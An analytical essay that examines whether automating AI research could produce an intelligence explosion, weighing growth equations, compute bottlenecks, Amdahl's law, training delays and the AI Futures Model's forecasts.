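Even if *r* is below 1, the initial jump in the workforce could make progress much faster for a while. Chan and colleagues' example leaves out this jump because it assumes the first doubling takes as long as it would at today's pace.

Suppose research immediately becomes ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner expects, and *r* is 0.7, with *b* still at 1.01. The first doubling takes about two weeks, and each one after that takes 23% longer than the last. Nine doublings take 11 months, instead of the nine years they would take without the initial boost. If doublings kept taking as long as they do today, nine would take 3.4 years. After 11 doublings, research has slowed to its present speed and the software is about 2,000 times as good.

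Davidson and Houlden combine the two effects. Their simulations begin when AI can do all AI research, and keep compute constant. Besides *r*, they vary the size of the initial speed-up, how much software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much is lost when more researchers work at the same time. They estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

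These chances apply only once research is fully automated, so they can't be used to predict when that will happen. They are also uncertain because *r* and progress at fixed compute are uncertain. The gap between them shows why the definition of an intelligence explosion matters. Three years of progress in one year would upset most plans for AI, but it is much less than the 118 years of human research that AI 2027 fits into about nine months.

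### When each round takes time

In the growth equation, software improves continuously, and each tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, AI has to build a better AI before the better one can speed up research. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether infinite growth is possible even in theory.

If a system's ability rises each round by the square of its current level, an ability of 2 grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite after any number of rounds. In the continuous version of the same rule, ability becomes infinite before the first round would have ended.

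A system can reach infinity by a certain date only if it completes infinitely many rounds of improvement before then. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the speed of computers doubles in two years, and computers do all the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years. The gains don't have to increase from round to round if the rounds shorten fast enough. But if the rounds shorten more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the first, their total length has no limit, and the system never reaches infinity, however large the gains.

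Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but it will soon run out of improvements unless the model itself also changes. He expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens generation times, become a very fast exponential once they reach their minimum, and finally level off. Growth might level off at the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier because the chips, the type of network or the training data can't support anything better.

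Takeoff can still be fast even if progress can't become infinite. Suppose each round doubles software quality, as in Chan and colleagues' example, but every round takes at least a month. The first nine doublings then take 18 months instead of 17. If the minimum is three months, about as long as a large training run, they take 29 months, and progress never gets more than 1.5 times as fast as at the start. Larger gains in each round could make up for some of that delay.

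Early measurements may not be enough to tell which kind of growth is happening. If some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, we could fit the growth equation to those figures and predict that the measure would eventually become infinite, but the same figures also fit a curve that never does. The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon could become infinite, as it does in AI 2027's timelines model, if an AI merely stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. That AI might still be unable to learn from experience or come up with a new idea.

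## Whether computing power for experiments is the limit

The growth equation includes the number of researchers but not the chips they use to test their ideas. Aschenbrenner considered the limited supply of these chips the most important obstacle. Critics argue that with a fixed stock of chips, adding researchers beyond some point would only lengthen the wait to run experiments.

An advocate might accept this and still expect research to stay fast once the automated workforce has learned to use every chip as well as possible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the sceptic's answer. Ideas get harder to find, so each one takes more experiments than the last. A lab that already makes the best use of its chips can't run more experiments, so its progress slows again. Davidson considers this the best objection to a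 software intelligence explosion, though it doesn't convince him.

### A ceiling that depends on one number

The objection turns on how well more thinking can replace experiments. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and usually estimate it for workers and machines. Their standard formula is

Y = (aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ)^(1/p)

For AI research, *K* is compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the speed of software progress, with all three set to 1 today. The weight *a* is the importance of compute, and *p* determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity is 1/(1 − *p*). If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and *p* is negative.

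If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, a negative *p* makes Lᵖ shrink towards zero, so *Y* approaches a^(1/p). With equal weights and a *p* of −0.5, that limit is (½)⁻², or 4, so progress could be at most four times as fast as today, however many researchers were added.

| *p* | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
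| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Aschenbrenner expects a million times the labour to speed up research tenfold, which requires a *p* of about −0.3 or higher. AI 2027's multiplier of 2,000 requires a *p* even closer to zero than −0.1. But with ten times the labour, every row of the table gives a speedup of between 1.8 and 3.2 times, so a lab that had increased its research labour tenfold would have trouble telling from its own results which row applied.

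In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing of 0.7, or a *p* of about −0.4. It concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, but calculated that with that value of *p*, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today. The economic estimates of *p* he had heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit research to between just under 2 and about 100 times today's speed.

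Davidson uses equal weights throughout and treats *a* as less important, but changing *a* also moves the ceiling a long way. If a lab divides its money sensibly, *a* should equal compute's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling for a *p* of −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. When *p* is 0 there is no ceiling, but fixed compute would still cut *r* by the same two-thirds.

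### Opposite answers from the same 27 observations

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI labs. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A lab that wants the most research for its money should therefore use more compute per researcher, and the more easily one can replace the other, the larger that increase should be.

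They put together 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and fitted

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and labs then use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes and removes the ceiling.

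Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. They calculated how many of these a lab could run by dividing its research compute by the compute of a frontier run. Although each calculation got cheaper, frontier runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't easily manage with less of it. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

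If the raw-compute version is right, a software explosion still depends on *r*. If the frontier-experiments version is right, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible. So the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs.

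The data are too poor to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every lab the same number of frontier experiments every year. Their frontier-experiments estimate therefore can't use any differences in how many a lab could run, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who don't do research, and many of their wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites.

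The raw-compute estimate isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300, too high to matter much early in a takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

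### Getting more research out of the same chips

The simplest reply to the objection is that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small models already works and that further research might improve it. This approach fails for methods like the transformer, whose advantage appears mainly at large scale.

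A lab might also find a better method and lack the compute to benefit from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab has more chips. But the paper also suggests that labs may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

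Davidson also argues that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. But Chan and colleagues point out that the same improvement also makes the lab's best model better. A lab that could run ten frontier-sized experiments before the improvement can still run only ten. The extra experiments therefore help only if researchers can learn enough from models well behind the frontier, which again depends on extrapolation.

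Davidson answers that over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer frontier-sized experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives recent figures of four- to fivefold annual growth for training runs and about 3.3-fold for the chip stock. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs the world's chips can support falls by roughly 18% to 34% a year.

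This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, in which progress is proportional to the number of frontier-sized experiments, but weaker evidence against milder forms. The leading labs' share of the world's chips may have grown, so the number of these experiments they could run may have fallen less than the worldwide number. Some of the measured algorithmic progress may also have needed the larger training runs.

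Labs could also move their researchers to work that needs less compute, such as building better tools around a model or designing experiments more carefully. Davidson thinks only one such approach has to work. Long-run estimates of *p* for whole economies are close to zero, and Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent ways to use more of whatever they have plenty of. People take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might take days or weeks. With unlimited labour, they wouldn't need chips, because they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads.

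The ways to make progress with little computing power may run out quickly, though. If the code that runs a lab's chips already gets 50% of the possible performance out of them, no amount of labour can more than double their performance. Reorganising research could also be slow if the lab has to run experiments to find out which new way of working is best.

Davidson's last major reply is that economists have estimated *p* in places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. A software explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster.

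All this is a good reason to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but it counts equally against any other value of *p*. Davidson prefers a range of −0.2 to 0, largely because he thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat so. He formed that view after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, and he accepts that a sceptic could defend a low ceiling. AI 2027's poll of AI safety researchers doesn't resolve this disagreement, because those researchers don't train frontier models. Guesses about the researchers who train them vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI progress would double in speed if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, while an Anthropic estimate it disputes implies they would have to work about 40 times as fast.

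If *p* is in Davidson's range, compute limits research only a little at first, but much more as labour grows. A thousand times the labour makes research 10 to 32 times as fast, while a million times the labour makes it anywhere from 24 to 1,000 times as fast. He tentatively puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%. He counts it as an explosion if effective training compute grows 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Tadepalli leaves the compute bottleneck to future work, so the finding that 49% of simulations ended in an explosion doesn't account for it.

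### How labs divide their compute

Better figures on research compute began to appear in 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-market filings from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | R&D compute spending, over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
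| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data, and on models they never released. At OpenAI, this other spending was more than nine times the cost of the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed that research used a third as much compute as training. The comparison is rough, because "training" in the news report they relied on may have included more than the final runs. Even if their ratio was wrong, their estimates wouldn't change as long as the ratio stayed the same over the years, because the constant in their equation would absorb the error. The spending figures cover only one year for each company, so they can't show whether the ratio changed.

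Some labs have stayed close to the leaders with far less compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The smaller labs' progress suggests that clever researchers can do a lot with few chips, or that followers can copy what the leaders' experiments have already established. There is direct evidence of copying by MiniMax, which Anthropic says extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Copying would not help the leading lab in a software explosion, because no lab would be ahead of it.

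OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used coding agents more. The company's compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how many more experiments researchers could have run with agents on the same chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

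That August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model. The following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarce. The figures don't show how much less useful those experiments were than the ones they replaced.

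OpenAI has also moved compute towards AI labour. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, and the paper found almost no data on what labs spend on running AI for research. If AI makes research labour cheaper, a rising share of lab budgets spent on labour, human and AI together, would suggest that labour and compute are substitutes, while a falling share would suggest that they are complements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) asks companies to track how they distribute compute and how much of their research spending goes on capital.

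An experiment would be more direct. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), don't find the evidence overwhelming for any bottleneck, including experiments, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

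In practice, the stock of chips would keep growing during a takeoff. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In the formula, tripling compute triples the limit, so a limit of 6 times today's speed becomes 18 times. Some of that gain would only offset ideas getting harder to find. Once a lab was near the limit, it could speed up further only as fast as it got new chips.

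## Whether unautomated tasks and waiting time are the limit

A lab with all the chips it wanted would still have some work that AI couldn't speed up. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much such leftovers matter. If a share *s* of the work stays as slow as before and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

If AI makes part of the research *k* times as fast and the remaining fraction *s* stays at its old speed, the research as a whole can't go more than 1/*s* times as fast, however large *k* gets. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes this as a hard upper bound. Suppose coding takes up half the time spent on AI research, and AI makes coding 100 times as fast. The research then takes 50.5% as long as before, so it goes only 1.98 times as fast. Making coding a million times as fast would raise that to just under 2.

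The table applies the law to AI 2027's multipliers.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Largest share that can stay at human speed | Hours in a 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 400 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 4% | 80 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | 0.4% | 8 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

Even these shares are too generous, because they assume that the rest of the work takes no time at all.

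### A bet against Amdahl's law

In his Second Thoughts critique of AI 2027, Steve Newman argues that the scenario is a bet against this law. He imagines AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but no better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. The numbers are illustrative, and Newman wishes AI 2027 had said more about which activities AI research involves.

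The law assumes that the work stays the same, but an AI that picks better experiments needs fewer of them and so spends less time waiting. Newman sketches how an AI might achieve a 2,500-fold speed-up by choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment. He thinks any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

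In an online discussion with Newman, defenders of the forecast replied that AI 2027 defines each milestone by its weakest necessary skill. A SAR has to do the whole job of the best human researcher, so if some skill still holds research up, the SAR hasn't arrived yet. One of AI 2027's authors qualified this slightly, saying that a SAR could be worse than people at a few activities, but not at many and not by much, or it couldn't do the job 30 times as fast. If an AI does Newman's ten leftover activities no better than a person but 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000.

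Newman answered that speed is little use for something AI does badly. If AIs choose experiments poorly, even many very fast AIs may be worth little, and people will have to keep choosing the experiments. But he agreed that this can't be true of a SAR as AI 2027 defines it. His disagreement was about how long it would take to get from the coder to the SAR, and how much the coder would speed up research.

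So the reply defends the SAR's multiplier, but it makes the SAR's date depend on when AI acquires the last necessary skill. Until then, Amdahl's law applies in full. AI 2027's method doesn't quite allow for this, because the multiplier rises steadily from 5 to 25 between the two milestones. A single missing skill could hold it near 5 until the end. The four years of human research in that gap would then take 0.8 calendar years instead of 0.36. If the multiplier also rose only at the end of each later gap, those gaps would take 0.76 and 0.38 years, and the whole takeoff would last just under two years instead of nine months.

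That would still be fast. The law slows progress more if the missing skill is hard to develop. If humans would need ten years to develop it, which is the top of AI 2027's range for the gap from coder to SAR, that gap alone would take two years at a multiplier of 5.

How likely that is depends partly on how many skills are necessary. Newman suspects that building better models takes many kinds of work, some far from what a machine-learning PhD covers. He thinks AI 2027 allows too little time if a SAR has to do all of it. One defender answered that expertise outside machine learning and software rarely matters, except perhaps for collecting data from people. For instance, researchers don't have to be great novelists to improve a model's fiction.

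*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the need for new ideas limits how much AI can speed up science. It divides scientific labour into routine work, about 90%, and new ideas that have to come one after another, about 10%. Adding more agents can't shorten that sequence, so science speeds up at most about tenfold. The 10% is an assumption, and the limit holds only if AI has new ideas no faster than people do. An agent thinking 30 times as fast could get through the same sequence sooner, except where it had to wait for a result before having the next idea.

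*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues the opposite using an imaginary AI company whose researchers are much slower than a normal lab's. If slow staff would greatly reduce the company's rate of progress, much faster staff should increase a normal lab's by a similar factor. The essay's best guess is that 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each 50 times as fast as a person, would speed up progress by a factor of about 20.

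But under Amdahl's law, slowing staff down can affect a project much more than speeding them up. If half of a project's time is waiting, staff who are 50 times slower make it take about 25 times as long, while staff who are 50 times faster only halve it. Labs have arranged their work around people who think at human speed, so some of this asymmetry is to be expected.

### Explosive growth with people still at work

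Amdahl's limit on the speedup rises as the share of work left to people shrinks. If people do 20% of the research and that share halves every six months, the limit rises from 5 times to 320 times in three years. Research can therefore keep accelerating as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found the same in a model of the wider economy. Their model has two feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI, they assumed AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, the point where its equations give infinite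 growth, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate didn't change this, provided automation advanced fast enough.

This is good evidence that people could still be doing most of the work outside software when growth takes off. It is less useful for judging AI 2027, because the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated and lets higher output fund more research. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate, or how much those tasks will slow down the rest.

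Forecasts of large gains don't always require AI to automate the last few per cent of tasks. In the median forecast of METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI will be doing over 99% of AI research by late 2032. Most of its simulations show research output increasing by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. The model has only eight parameters. It assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate, so these gains don't come from software alone.

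### Fifteen per cent for each point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests whether AI is already helping enough for progress to speed up by itself, with no growth in compute or human labour. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration, and it doesn't require full automation. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better algorithms

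The paper measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It estimates the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each been growing about threefold a year. The third number is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

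Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The paper describes this as very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded.

Both the 9% and the 15% could easily be wrong. The survey measured labour uplift, and if labour makes up a third of research effort, the 9% falls to about 3%. But the paper also cites an estimate that software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below what the engineers reported.

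The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the return has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues conclude that the newest systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

Progress could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. The paper considers a system with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI that can improve only one of them. If both start out needing the same amount of compute, AI can at most halve the total. The paper calls the result a growth spurt. AI will probably help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

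### Too many researchers at once

Even if AI could do every task, Trammell's limit on how many researchers a lab can use at once would remain. One calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out this limit by assuming that each doubling of researchers makes research about 1.7 times as fast, however many there already are. On that assumption, the paper estimates that AI could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade. But the paper also notes Trammell's point that a growing workforce might take the easily divided tasks first, so that each further doubling helps less.

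The point at which returns start to fall can greatly change the speedup. If each doubling of the number of researchers makes research about 1.7 times as fast, a million times as many researchers would make it about 32,000 times as fast. If that holds only for the first thousandfold increase, and each later doubling makes research just 1.2 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 1,000 times. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured where returns start to fall for AI research.

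Trammell's limit applies to research but not to ordinary production. It would weaken the research loop in Davidson and colleagues' model, but AI could still increase output, which could pay for more chips.

### Waiting for the next model to train

Training a lab's next model can take three months or more. Until the training run finishes, the lab's automated researchers are still based on the current model, and they can't make the run finish sooner by thinking faster.

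Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this. A lab can keep improving the same model through post-training, or use more efficient algorithms to reach a given ability with a shorter run. With the second method, the shorter the run, the smaller the improvement. Suppose a lab's algorithms become ten times as efficient. On the same chips, another three-month run would use ten times the effective compute of the last one, a one-month run would use a little over three times as much, and a nine-day run would only match the old model. It is unclear how far either method can go, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much slow processes like these would hold back progress.

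A lab has to train an AI before it can benefit from better software, so in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added an explicit simulation of the leading AI's training run to its forecasting model. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The delay hardly changes slow takeoffs, but it removes much of the feedback that makes the fastest ones fast. If software quality doubles every four and a half months, less than one doubling happens during a three-month training run. If it doubles every two weeks, about six do, and the AI researchers making these discoveries don't benefit from them until the run ends, so the next doubling doesn't come any sooner.

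Experiments also have to run in sequence when each depends on the result of the last. By the hand calculation, AI 2027's final gap, from SIAR to superintelligence, fits 95 years of human research into about seven weeks. At one small training run a week, the AI could do seven in a row in that time, while human researchers could do almost 5,000 in 95 years. The AI could run many more experiments in parallel, but it would have only seven chances to learn from the results. Hour-long experiments would allow more than 1,000 rounds, but they would help only if experiments that small were a good enough guide to large models.

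### Data and feedback from outside the lab

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

It isn't clear how much a shortage of data would matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, which would make a shortage serious. But it also cites a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data. Filtering the data for the first stage of training seems to give only a one-time boost. Labs have more room to improve the practice problems they use later in training, and AI could help write those.

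Practice problems work best where a computer can check the answer. Newman uses Waymo, whose work on self-driving cars goes back about 20 years, as an example of learning from real-world experience instead. Its engineers test the cars on real roads, fix what goes wrong and test again. In San Francisco, Waymo kept idle cars in a rented car park next to two apartment buildings, and they honked at one another in the middle of the night, which nobody seems to have foreseen. AI 2027's pace leaves almost no time to learn from such surprises, so its AIs would have to become superhuman at running a business with little experience of doing so.

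Scientists already have this problem in the laboratory. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 American and British researchers. Respondents reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week, which would make their work about 1.2 times as fast in a 40-hour week. But nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helped less with the experiments themselves.

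AI research has an advantage here because its experiments run on computers. A software intelligence explosion might therefore produce AI that is extraordinarily good at improving algorithms and doing mathematics, but improves much more slowly at everything else. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The resulting AI would still change AI research dramatically, but it wouldn't meet AI 2027's definition of superintelligence, which covers every cognitive task.

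One reply is that a narrow acceleration might spread to other areas. The paper suggests that an AI working only to improve benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, and then use that ability elsewhere. A defender of AI 2027 made a similar point to Newman, arguing that a SAR would probably need to learn about as efficiently as a person does, and could then pick up most other jobs quickly. Such efficient learning would greatly reduce how much experience an AI needed, but it wouldn't make a clinical trial finish sooner.

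## The AI Futures Model, which joins arrival and acceleration

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's separate forecasts of arrival and takeoff with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. Any compute that a lab builds up before takeoff is therefore still available when takeoff begins, whereas the earlier takeoff forecast held training compute fixed. The earlier forecasts also mostly left out how scarce chips, tasks that AI can't do and slow training runs all limit research at the same time, and how the balance between them shifts as AI improves.

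The simulation repeats a loop in which researchers and AIs run experiments and use the results to improve the lab's software. Better software raises effective compute, which makes the next AI better at research. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the lab can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. Together, these determine the speed of software progress.

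METR counts 33 parameters in the model. Data support only some of them, and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses. The simulation runs many times with different parameter values. Each forecaster enters their own estimates, so Lifland and Kokotajlo get different forecasts from the same equations.

### Automating coding

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

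The main input to the December version is the trend in METR's time horizons. METR extrapolates this trend over calendar time, but the model extrapolates it over effective compute, so the horizon grows more slowly if investment or chip production slows down and faster if AI speeds up research.

To predict when the AC will arrive, the forecasters have to guess how long its time horizon must be. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the AC would need a horizon of 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that adds nearly three and a half years.

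They also have to guess the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo's settings give an AC in 2029 if doublings get easier as the horizon grows, and in 2034 if they don't. An exponential with the four-month doubling time of recent years gives 2030.

Kokotajlo is nervous about relying on this trend at all. The people METR timed on the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled, and its curve-fitting method can lower a model's horizon when the model gets better at some tasks. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and to time people on. He worries that METR will have mostly stopped measuring horizons by 2027, when it would matter most to know whether the curve was bending upwards.

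### Automating research taste

The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can also choose experiments as well as the best human.

Automated coding speeds up this stage, but with diminishing returns as it improves. In the model, multiplying the number of coders by 100 is worth about as much as making the existing coders ten times as fast. The coders also have to share the lab's chips, and the model combines coding labour and compute with the same substitution formula that Davidson used. Its median *p* of about −0.155 falls within the range he prefers. At that value, with equal weights on the two inputs, even unlimited coding labour would multiply the number of experiments by at most about 90.

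The rest depends on how good the AI's research taste is when the automated coder arrives and how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows. Nobody has a long record of AI's research taste, so the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. With Kokotajlo's December settings, AI has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company in about May 2030, when automated coders are making coding roughly ten times as fast. He thought that sounded about right.

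The comparison with other skills may be too optimistic, because research taste is much harder to score. Historical records of AI's progress exist only for skills that people have found a way to score, and AI can often practise those skills.

### The taste-only singularity

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Suppose that from then on the lab gets no more chips and coding gets no faster. An AI with better taste chooses better experiments, which lead to better software and so to an AI with even better taste. Meanwhile, the lab uses up the easier ideas. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of the progress multiplier takes less time than the one before. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity.

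They measure it by dividing the length of each doubling by the length of the previous one:

ratio = 2^(h/t − 1)

Here *h* is how quickly ideas get harder to find and *t* is how quickly taste improves. With Lifland's median settings, *h* is 0.315 and *t* is 0.248, so the ratio is 2^0.27, or about 1.2. Each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so there is no taste-only singularity. AI 2027's takeoff forecast implied a ratio of about 0.7.

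The table shows the difference this makes if the first doubling takes six months.

| Ratio | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings, about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, as in AI 2027 | 1 week | 19 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2, the new median | 2.6 years | 13 years |

A simulated takeoff is faster than the table suggests for the same ratio, because the lab also gets more chips and automated coding still helps a little. But it slows down as the AI approaches the limits of intelligence, which the formula ignores.

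The ratio varies a lot around its median. It is below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it is at least as favourable to fast takeoff as AI 2027's. Small changes to the settings can also move the ratio from one side of 1 to the other. In August 2026, after seeing early results from a test of research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. He also raised the value of the best researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median researcher's. Kokotajlo's figures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were 3 and 4.

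If *t* grows in proportion to the first number and the logarithm of the second, and nothing else changes, Lifland's new figures lower the ratio from 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo's lower it to about 0.9, which implies a taste-only singularity. A modest disagreement about a number that researchers have only begun to measure therefore puts the two forecasters on opposite sides of the threshold for that singularity.

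Davidson and Houlden approached the same question through software efficiency, starting from how much less compute AI needs each year to reach the same performance. They raised their estimate because AI also gets smarter, and expressed all these gains as extra researchers working in parallel. Their central value for *r* in the growth equation is 1.2, which means that progress accelerates. The corresponding number in the AI Futures Model is *t*/*h*, which is 0.79 with Lifland's December settings, so progress slows down.

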